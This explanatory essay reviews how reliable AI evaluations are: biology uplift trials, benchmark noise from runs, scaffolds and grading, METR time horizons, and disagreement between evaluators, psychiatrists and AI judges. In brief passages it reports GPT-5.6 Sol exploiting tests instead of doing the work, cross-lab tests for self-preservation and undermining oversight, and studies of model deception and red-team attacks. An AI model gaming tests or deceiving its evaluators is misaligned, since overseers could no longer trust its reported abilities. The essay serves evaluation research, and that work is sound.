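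For a typical task of this kind, the statistical model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, even though slightly fewer people finished in the AI group. The estimate is above 1 because the model also draws on results from the other tasks, so a reader who doubts that help with growing cells carries over to assembling DNA has good reason to doubt this estimate.

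This analysis deserves less weight than the primary outcome because the team chose it after the low completion rates were known. A team in that position can keep trying statistical models until one gives a more interesting answer, even without meaning to mislead. Hong and colleagues took some precautions. They labelled the analysis as post hoc, fitted four models, and picked the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. They also reported that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though the models disagreed about individual tasks. The 1.4 is probably the best available guess at the size of the effect and a sensible hypothesis for the next trial to test, but it doesn't confirm that the effect exists.

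Other results also lean toward the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference that just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 62.5%, which is significant (p = 0.025). I would be wary of relying on the second result, because dropping the people who left early undoes some of the random assignment. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked within the tasks, but anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so the 22 comparisons are largely the same comparison repeated.

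The trial was slow as well as expensive, taking a team of four over a year. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, counts four frontier models released while it was running. Two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added partway through, Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The AI group therefore had a changing mix of models, and newer ones had appeared by the time the results came out in February 2026. METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than skilled staff, since developing LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million. That comparison somewhat favors trials, because a set of questions can be rerun on later models at little expense, while a trial can't. METR proposes running large trials on a regular schedule, independent of model releases.

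### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier, smaller laboratory trial showed that a handful of participants can't settle much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine three-day task in bacterial genetics. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

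On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users and one of the five internet users completed the task. After a second attempt, the totals were four ChatGPT users and three internet users, and a chemical check confirmed the product for three of those four and two of those three. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. With one success among the internet users, all five ChatGPT users would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

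Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for this kind of study, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend detailed observation instead. In an early version of the study, for instance, a talking, video-enabled ChatGPT kept directing volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button, which completion rates would not have revealed. They are right that observing ten people's mistakes can be more informative than scoring them. But a developer deciding whether to add safeguards still needs a numerical estimate of the effect's size, even one with a wide interval and without a finding of statistical significance.

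### Trials on paper

Most of the earlier trials had people plan an attack, which is cheaper than having them carry out laboratory work. In a RAND study using models from the summer of 2023, 15 teams wrote plans for a biological attack with or without AI, and the graders' scores showed no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64).

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts who didn't know which group an answer came from scored its accuracy out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The biologists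 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one, so the study can't show whether expertise explains the biologists' larger gain.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences were significant, but a footnote says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had looked only at that measure and made no correction for multiple tests. The study compared the groups on several measures for each task, separately for experts and students. To guard against false alarms from so many tests, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant would make 50 tests and a threshold of 0.1%.

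Both readings are statistically valid. The correction is standard when researchers search through many results without having named one in advance, and a critic could fairly complain if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy afterwards. But the study was meant to warn of danger, and the correction makes a warning less likely. With 25 people in each group, an effect must be about 0.7 standard deviations for even an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and well over one standard deviation at a significance threshold of 0.1%. OpenAI points out that the usual methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in a safety test a false negative may do much more harm. The simplest remedy is to name a single primary outcome beforehand, as Active Site later did, so that no correction is needed.

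OpenAI had a safety reason for keeping the study small, since every participant learned something about making biological weapons. A bigger sample, or a repeat for the next model, would have spread that knowledge further.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes the most recent trial based on written plans. Before a model's release, people with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group worked without the model, another used it from the start, and a third worked without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which group had written them. The results met the team's preset criteria for "material uplift" only for radiological attacks.

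The third group increases statistical power by comparing each person's second plan with their own first plan, which removes the differences between people, a large part of the noise. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra day rather than the model.

### Large gains on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI models.

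On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts with only the internet 22%. On most tasks, however, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Many novices apparently submitted worse answers than the model could have given them.

The trial with 57 people produced a clearer result than the one with 153 because ten of its participants, who had no science background, answered many questions, some with AI and some without. They served as their own controls and supplied far more data per person, but much of the result therefore depends on the habits of ten people. Zhang and colleagues also alternated the two conditions for this group in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random, and participants knew when they had AI. These limitations seem unlikely to account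 for a tripling of accuracy.

### Why the results disagree

The novices in Zhang's and Active Site's trials used similar models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Luck isn't a very good explanation for the different results either, because the two intervals only just overlap. At a base rate of 5%, the low end of Zhang's interval corresponds to a 2.4-fold increase in the success rate, and the high end of Active Site's is a 2.62-fold increase.

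The more likely explanation is that answering questions and doing laboratory work call for different kinds of help. One of Zhang's results supports this. AI access made no significant difference on a long virology exercise (53% with it, 58% without), for which the organisers had given every participant the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI group's advantage, because nobody had to find the information. Omitted instructions and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret. But if much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding information, the model should help less in a laboratory, where people also have to keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

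The experts who write test questions have also already identified the problem and described it in technical language. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, guess the cause and describe the problem well enough to get a useful reply, and may not recognise a bad one. In the Active Site trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. AI users placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, but their orders were correct about equally often.

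For these reasons Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate how much an untrained novice gains. METR worries that trials may understate it, because they measure the model and the user's skill with it together. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants had four hours of training, worked alone and were forbidden to study at home. A determined attacker could take months, work with others and use tools built on the model since its release. Heavier AI users in the trial didn't do significantly better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence because the interval around the result is so wide (an odds ratio from 0.71 to 2.73).

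I think both views are probably right. A benchmark can exaggerate what a novice gained from a model in eight weeks, and the trial can still underestimate what someone more patient would gain. The trial also made some things easier than in real life by supplying the laboratory and materials. That helped both groups, so it probably inflated the success rates more than it distorted the gap between them.

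The laboratory trials excluded experts, which is a bigger omission because experts start closer to being able to do harm, ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030, though the same forecasters had overestimated the first result. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would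 have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an AI-group rate of 11%, but about an 86% chance of detecting an increase of 15 percentage points.

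## How much does a result change with the run, the test setup and the scoring rule?

In an uplift trial, much of the noise comes from differences between the participants. Testing a model without participants removes that source of noise, but scores still vary when the evaluator repeats the same test. They can vary much more when someone changes the scaffold, the computer or the rule for counting a success. Most of the evidence comes from coding and office tasks, which are cheap to repeat, rather than from tests of dangerous capabilities.

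### The same test twice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the model has to resolve a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check the result. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, and repeated all 500 tasks ten times in each of the twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

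The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two models with one score each would have to differ by about 4.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5) before run-to-run noise became an unlikely explanation, yet papers often present gains of two or three points as progress. Averaging ten scores for each model reduces the required difference to about 1.3 points. With only 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation of a single score would be about 4.7 points.

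Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, didn't reduce the variation at all, though in theory it should make all ten scores identical. Servers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so one different word can lead it to open a different file, see a different error message and try a different fix. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text.

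Setting the temperature to zero can also change a model's average score. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold, while Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who chooses zero to make a test repeatable may therefore underestimate the model, and the results may still vary between runs.

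When a test has few tasks, a couple of changed results can change the score substantially. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which a model handles requests from a simulated customer. Both runs used identical settings, including a temperature of zero, but the model scored 0.733 on the first and 0.867 on the second. Two tasks changed from failure to success, and the other 13 results did not change. If a rule set the limit at 0.8, the model would have been below it on the first run and above it on the second. The customer was also a language model, so some of the variation may have come from the customer's messages.

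Evaluators can also use this variation by reporting results over several attempts. In the scaffold its developers trained it in, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure is more relevant to the risk of someone producing a working exploit, since they can keep trying until one works, while the all-five figure matters more for a safeguard, which has to hold every time.

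### One model in several scaffolds

In the same experiment, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, where it had been trained. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would have judged the two models about equal, even though Devstral 2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. Repeating the test ten times in just one scaffold would have made the evaluator more confident without revealing that the result depends on the scaffold.

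The most capable models show similar gaps. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The scores ranged from 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Companies that submit entries have an incentive to tune their scaffolds to the benchmark, so the gap might be smaller on tasks the companies had never seen.

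*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Much of its evidence comes from other people's leaderboards. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other.

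Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *ShellBench*, which had 53,100 runs. They tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, using five scaffolds. Over the 11 models tested in all five, the average score per scaffold ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. The average score per model ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%.

These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. ShellBench included some weak models, which widened the range of scores between models. Its top three models were only 1.1 points apart, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 64.7% in one scaffold and 53.2% in another. Averaging each scaffold's scores across models also hides effects that partly cancel out. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code. Before a release,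 an evaluator needs to know how much the score of the model being released depends on the scaffold, which they can't learn from an average over other models.

In one extreme case, the scaffold accounted for almost all of the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which a model has to fetch trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The original scaffold handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the team had the models do those jobs and compared the submissions with the correct records, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

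Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and scaffold for this reason. It also warns that some scaffolds adjust how much reasoning a model does, in ways an evaluator cannot see or correct.

### Memory, time, tokens and tools

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can change coding scores by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on computing resources and found a 6-point difference in scores between the most and least generous (p < 0.01).

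According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's work, providing up to about three times the computing resources a task specifies mainly prevents spurious failures, such as when the system shuts down a program that briefly needs more memory than its limit. Resources beyond that help the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before, because it can use heavier methods, such as installing a large software package or trying thousands of possible answers. An evaluator should provide enough resources to eliminate the spurious failures. How much more to provide depends on the attacker the test is supposed to represent, who may have a very large machine.

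Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare time, processor capacity and memory, and then choosing limits that no longer affected the scores. Timeouts and errors became rarer, and most of the remaining errors were refusals or answers that exceeded the output limit. Without such calibration, a time limit partly measures speed. A model on a slow or busy server completes fewer steps before time runs out, and the evaluator records a failure unrelated to ability.

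A limit on output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, can cap a score by simple arithmetic. One ComtradeBench task required the model to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens, but the test allowed only 6,000 for some models and 12,000 for others. With 6,000 tokens, even a perfect model could submit only about 111 records, or 15% of the total. The test combines precision (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall (the share of correct records that the model submitted) in a score called F₁:

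F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With perfect precision and a recall of 0.15, the highest possible score is about 0.26. With a budget of 12,000 tokens, the maximum is about 0.46. None of the six models that tried the task averaged above 0.13, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues excluded the task from their main results. In a test of dangerous capability, a token budget like this would make any model look safe.

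Giving an agent more tools doesn't always improve its results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a company that cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Internet access can also let a model look up the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, took two benchmarks built from public software and reran them with each project's version history hidden and most of the network blocked. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6's scores in the ordinary and stricter environments differed by less than 1 point, but the newer Opus 4.8's differed by 9.1 points. Comparing the two models in the ordinary environment may therefore measure their skill at finding existing solutions as well as their programming skill.

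### The form of the question and the rule for grading it

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions, each both with and without answer choices. Some questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The percentages below are the shares of safe or correct answers.

| Subject | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
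| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (no safety content) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The ranking also changed with the question format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led in the open-ended version, by 75.0% to 60.0%. Scoring differed too, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones. The results therefore show the effect of changing the whole procedure, as an evaluator does by choosing one version of a benchmark, and not the effect of question wording alone.

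The main experiment scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model answer them, and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

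Some of that drop came from a change in the question. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the copies working on the parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 of the questions. On these, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Llama 4 did not recover at all, so the missing options can't explain the whole drop.

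On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold had opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. Opus resisted sycophancy 49.0% of the time without a scaffold and 32.2% with map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama's rate rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus resisted more than four times as often as Llama without a scaffold, but their rates were nearly equal with map-reduce. The average change across the five models in this part of the study was only 0.4 points, so the average alone would suggest that the scaffold made no difference.

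Small scoring decisions can also reverse a finding. For questions about refusals, Gringras used a language model as the judge. A simpler program that looked for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one of the milder scaffolds, Gemini 3 Pro became 1.6 points less safe on the multiple-choice benchmarks if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if Gringras left them out.

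The study has limits, most of which Gringras points out. The models date from February 2026, and the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, not weapons or deliberate deception. The scaffolds are simple ones written for the study, so their internal prompts could explain some of the effects. Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was also one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered the share of safe answers by 5.6 points when its results were excluded. The comparison of question forms used only 30 to 70 questions for each safety subject. The effects may therefore not be the same size in a test of, say, hacking ability, but the same mechanism could operate there, since any scaffold that breaks up a task may alter it without the evaluator noticing.

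The strictness of the grading can matter even more than the form of the question. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts (98%) chose the right venue, but only 152 (29%) passed. A pass required meeting all nine criteria in the rubric, and 331 attempts failed only because the answer did not name the files it relied on. A grading rule can also be too lenient. ComtradeBench's original rule checked the form of a submission but did not compare it with the correct records, so an invented set of records scored the same as the real one.

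### How METR counts cheating

METR's time horizon converts results on many tasks into a single number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR runs the model on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

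For a capable model, the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose β is 1, which makes the odds of success *h*/*t*. A model that solves two thirds of eight-hour tasks has odds of 2 to 1 and a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves 80% of them, about 13 points more, the odds are 4 to 1 and the horizon doubles to 32 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's tests by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the 89-day doubling time that METR had estimated in January for models since 2024, that difference equals about 13 months of progress. METR does not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure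 horizons above 16 hours.

None of the three ways of counting an attempt in which the model cheated is obviously right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underrate the model. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done about as well on that task as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Publishing all three results, as METR did, at least shows how much the result depends on the choice.

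The curve-fitting also adds some uncertainty. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% drop would reduce a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours, even though the AI model did nothing different during the test.

### What a published interval covers

If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = tasks + runs + scaffold + computing resources + scoring and analysis

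An evaluator who tests a model with one scaffold, one computer and one scoring rule can usually estimate only the first two terms, so the published interval covers only those. The last three terms don't appear in the data because the evaluator never varied them.

The published margins for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench leave out much of the variation between scaffolds. The model's scores in nine scaffolds have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, but the published margins are 1.6 to 2.9 points either side of each score. If those nine scaffolds were a random sample, an interval for the model's score in another scaffold of the same kind would have to extend at least 13 points either side of the average.

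Even that wider interval shouldn't be symmetric for a test of dangerous capability, because the errors don't balance around the published score. A poor scaffold, a tight memory limit or a small token budget usually hides ability, while leaked answers and cheating inflate the score. With Claude Code, Opus 4.6 scores 58.0%, plus or minus 2.9. A developer relying on that range would put the model's limit at about 61%, although anyone using ForgeCode could already get close to 80%.

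## Would a different evaluator reach the same conclusion?

Evaluators choose the scaffold, the token limit and the grading rule, and another evaluator might choose differently. Two careful teams can disagree about a model because they tested different things, because one worked harder to bring out the model's ability, or because they graded the same answers differently. They can also agree on every grade and still draw different conclusions. These disagreements need different remedies. For example, a shared grading guide won't help if one team never tested the scenario in which the model misbehaves.

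### Three institutes, one model

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the clearest comparison between evaluators. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on two harmless skills, school arithmetic and reading comprehension.

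On the arithmetic test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4%, plus or minus 0.5 points, in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about six in ten of the errors it first recorded came from the test rather than the model.

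The reading test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The British team gave plain instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3%. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5%. The American team gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7%. This time the scores differed because of the amount of elicitation, not because a team had made a mistake. These teams met every week to compare methods, so evaluators working separately would probably differ more.

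The network's later exercises provide less evidence about differences between evaluators, because the members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced each institute's role in the three published exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. In its section on fraud and leaks of private data, Singapore ran the main tests while other members translated tasks and graded the results. France and South Korea ran variations of those tests, and France used a different model.

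In the hacking section of the same exercise, Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office tested two open models from a common baseline, then each varied different settings. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, analyse the results by setting, not by institute. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, but changing the benchmark made a very large difference. With a budget of about 150,000 tokens, one model solved more than half of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark, while neither solved much more than 5% of those in Cybench. Two evaluators who chose different benchmarks could therefore give very different accounts of the same model's hacking ability.

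### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house tests on the other's public models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse, and tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. They switched off some of the safeguards outside the models. OpenAI (2025) published its own results the same day and presented the exchange as a way to expose each company's models to new and difficult scenarios.

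The exchange was useful for that purpose. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves more choices than any one team can explore. But because each company used its own scenarios, the exchange couldn't show how closely two evaluators would agree. A difference between the two reports could come from the models, the scenarios or the grading. To isolate the effect of the evaluator, both companies would have had to test the same models for the same behaviour, each designing its test without seeing the other's.

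Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a dangerous capability in a frontier model. SecureBio and Irregular both assessed GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio tested biology and Irregular tested hacking. UK AISI and OpenAI's external testers both attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, but OpenAI changed them between the two attempts. So there is no measurement of how much a biological or cyber capability result would change with a different evaluator. In the institutes' reading test, elicitation alone produced a gap of more than nine points, but the gap for a long hacking task could be smaller or much larger.

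### Why red teams' success rates are hard to compare

Teams that attack a model's safeguards often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they got forbidden help. Two teams can measure the same safeguards correctly and report different rates because they define an attempt differently. If a model gives in to a certain kind of request 5% of the time, a team that tries each request once will report about 5%, while a team that tries each one 20 times and counts any success will report about 64%, assuming the tries are independent.

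The success rate also depends on which requests the team chose, how skilled its members were, how long they had, and whether they could learn from each refusal. A low rate may reflect weak attackers rather than strong safeguards. The team then has to decide what counts as success. A tester who counts any failure to refuse could score a vague answer about a pathogen as a success, while a biologist who checks whether the answer would work could score it as a failure.

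An experiment at Microsoft shows how much the choice of attacker can matter, although it measured honesty rather than resistance to attack. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 six-turn conversations. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, played the user, and GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. The judge found no deception in 82% of the conversations, and repeat runs with the same settings gave 82% to 87%. When GPT-5.5 replaced Grok as the user, with the tested model, scenarios and judge unchanged, the figure rose above 90%.

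Some red-team results are in different units. UK AISI's result for GPT-5.5 was six hours of expert work, while SecureBio's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was a 66% refusal rate. Even if both teams had tested the same model, no calculation could convert hours of work into a refusal rate.

### Three psychiatrists grade the same answers

When several people grade the same set of answers, the scores vary for three reasons: the answers differ in quality, some graders are stricter than others, and graders react differently to particular answers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from the answers:

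ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means any single grader would give the same scores as any other, and an ICC of 0 means a grader's score gives no information about the answer. This version of the ICC measures the reliability of one grader, which matters for safety tests because a small team often has only one expert per subject.

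Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 answers from four AI models to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide, practised using it together in a 90-minute session, and didn't know which model had written which answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist, ranged from 0.087 for whether the answer made the AI's limits clear to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

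Much of the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Another gave a 4 to 170 answers, 163 of which the first had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both had understood the guide, but they disagreed about what a good answer should contain. They also disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where a mistake is less likely to be fatal.

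Averaging several graders makes a score more stable. For *k* graders,

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the lowest coefficient only from 0.087 to about 0.22. By this formula, it would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the level that Jafari and colleagues call excellent. Even then, the average would be stable but would combine incompatible standards. If half of psychiatrists want an explicit reminder and half don't, the average reflects the mix of people on the panel and may match nobody's view of a good answer.

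An ICC can also be low because the answers being scored hardly differ in quality. The psychiatrists' scores for severity were usually within about half a point of their average, which is fairly close on a five-point scale but not close enough to separate answers of similar quality. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how much psychiatrists in general would disagree. The study is strong evidence that training and a shared guide don't guarantee agreement. It is weaker evidence about the experts who graded the attack plans in OpenAI's and Amazon's uplift trials, because a step in a laboratory procedure is more likely to have a right answer than a kind reply to a distressed person is.

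### AI judges disagree too

Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges because people can't read thousands of transcripts in a few days. An AI judge can be very consistent with itself. When Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same 120 conversations five more times, the share it labeled free of deception stayed between 81% and 83%. They then had three judges score conversations from three models, with the following results.

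| Model tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last depending on the judge. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges both rank their own model first. This might be favouritism, or each model might define deception differently and have learned to behave according to its own definition.

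The top row also shows that similar totals can hide disagreement. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but they disagreed on 26 of its 120 conversations. At least one judge flagged 36 conversations as deceptive, and both flagged only 10 of those. The judges agreed on 94 of the 120 conversations, but two judges flagging at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 83. The Opus judge more often objected when the model gave way a little under pressure from the user, and the GPT-5.5 judge more often objected to plain factual errors.

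*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) found clearer signs of favouritism. Smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded 3,000 messages that models from the same three companies had written to users seeking support or coaching. On a five-point composite scale, the Google judge gave its own family's messages an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges. The Google judge also found far fewer failures, marking 9.7% of crisis responses as failures, compared with 30.8% for the Anthropic judge. Averaging the three judges' scores would therefore make the panel more lenient about the most dangerous messages.

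The judges did agree fairly well on whether a person in the conversation was in crisis, a yes-or-no question. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was about 0.80 for that question and 0.24 for empathy. A narrower question can therefore make graders much more consistent, though it may leave out what the evaluator most wanted to know. Keeman and Keeman compared the judges with only one psychologist, who had helped design the test. They also offer their own judge model, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones are unreliable.

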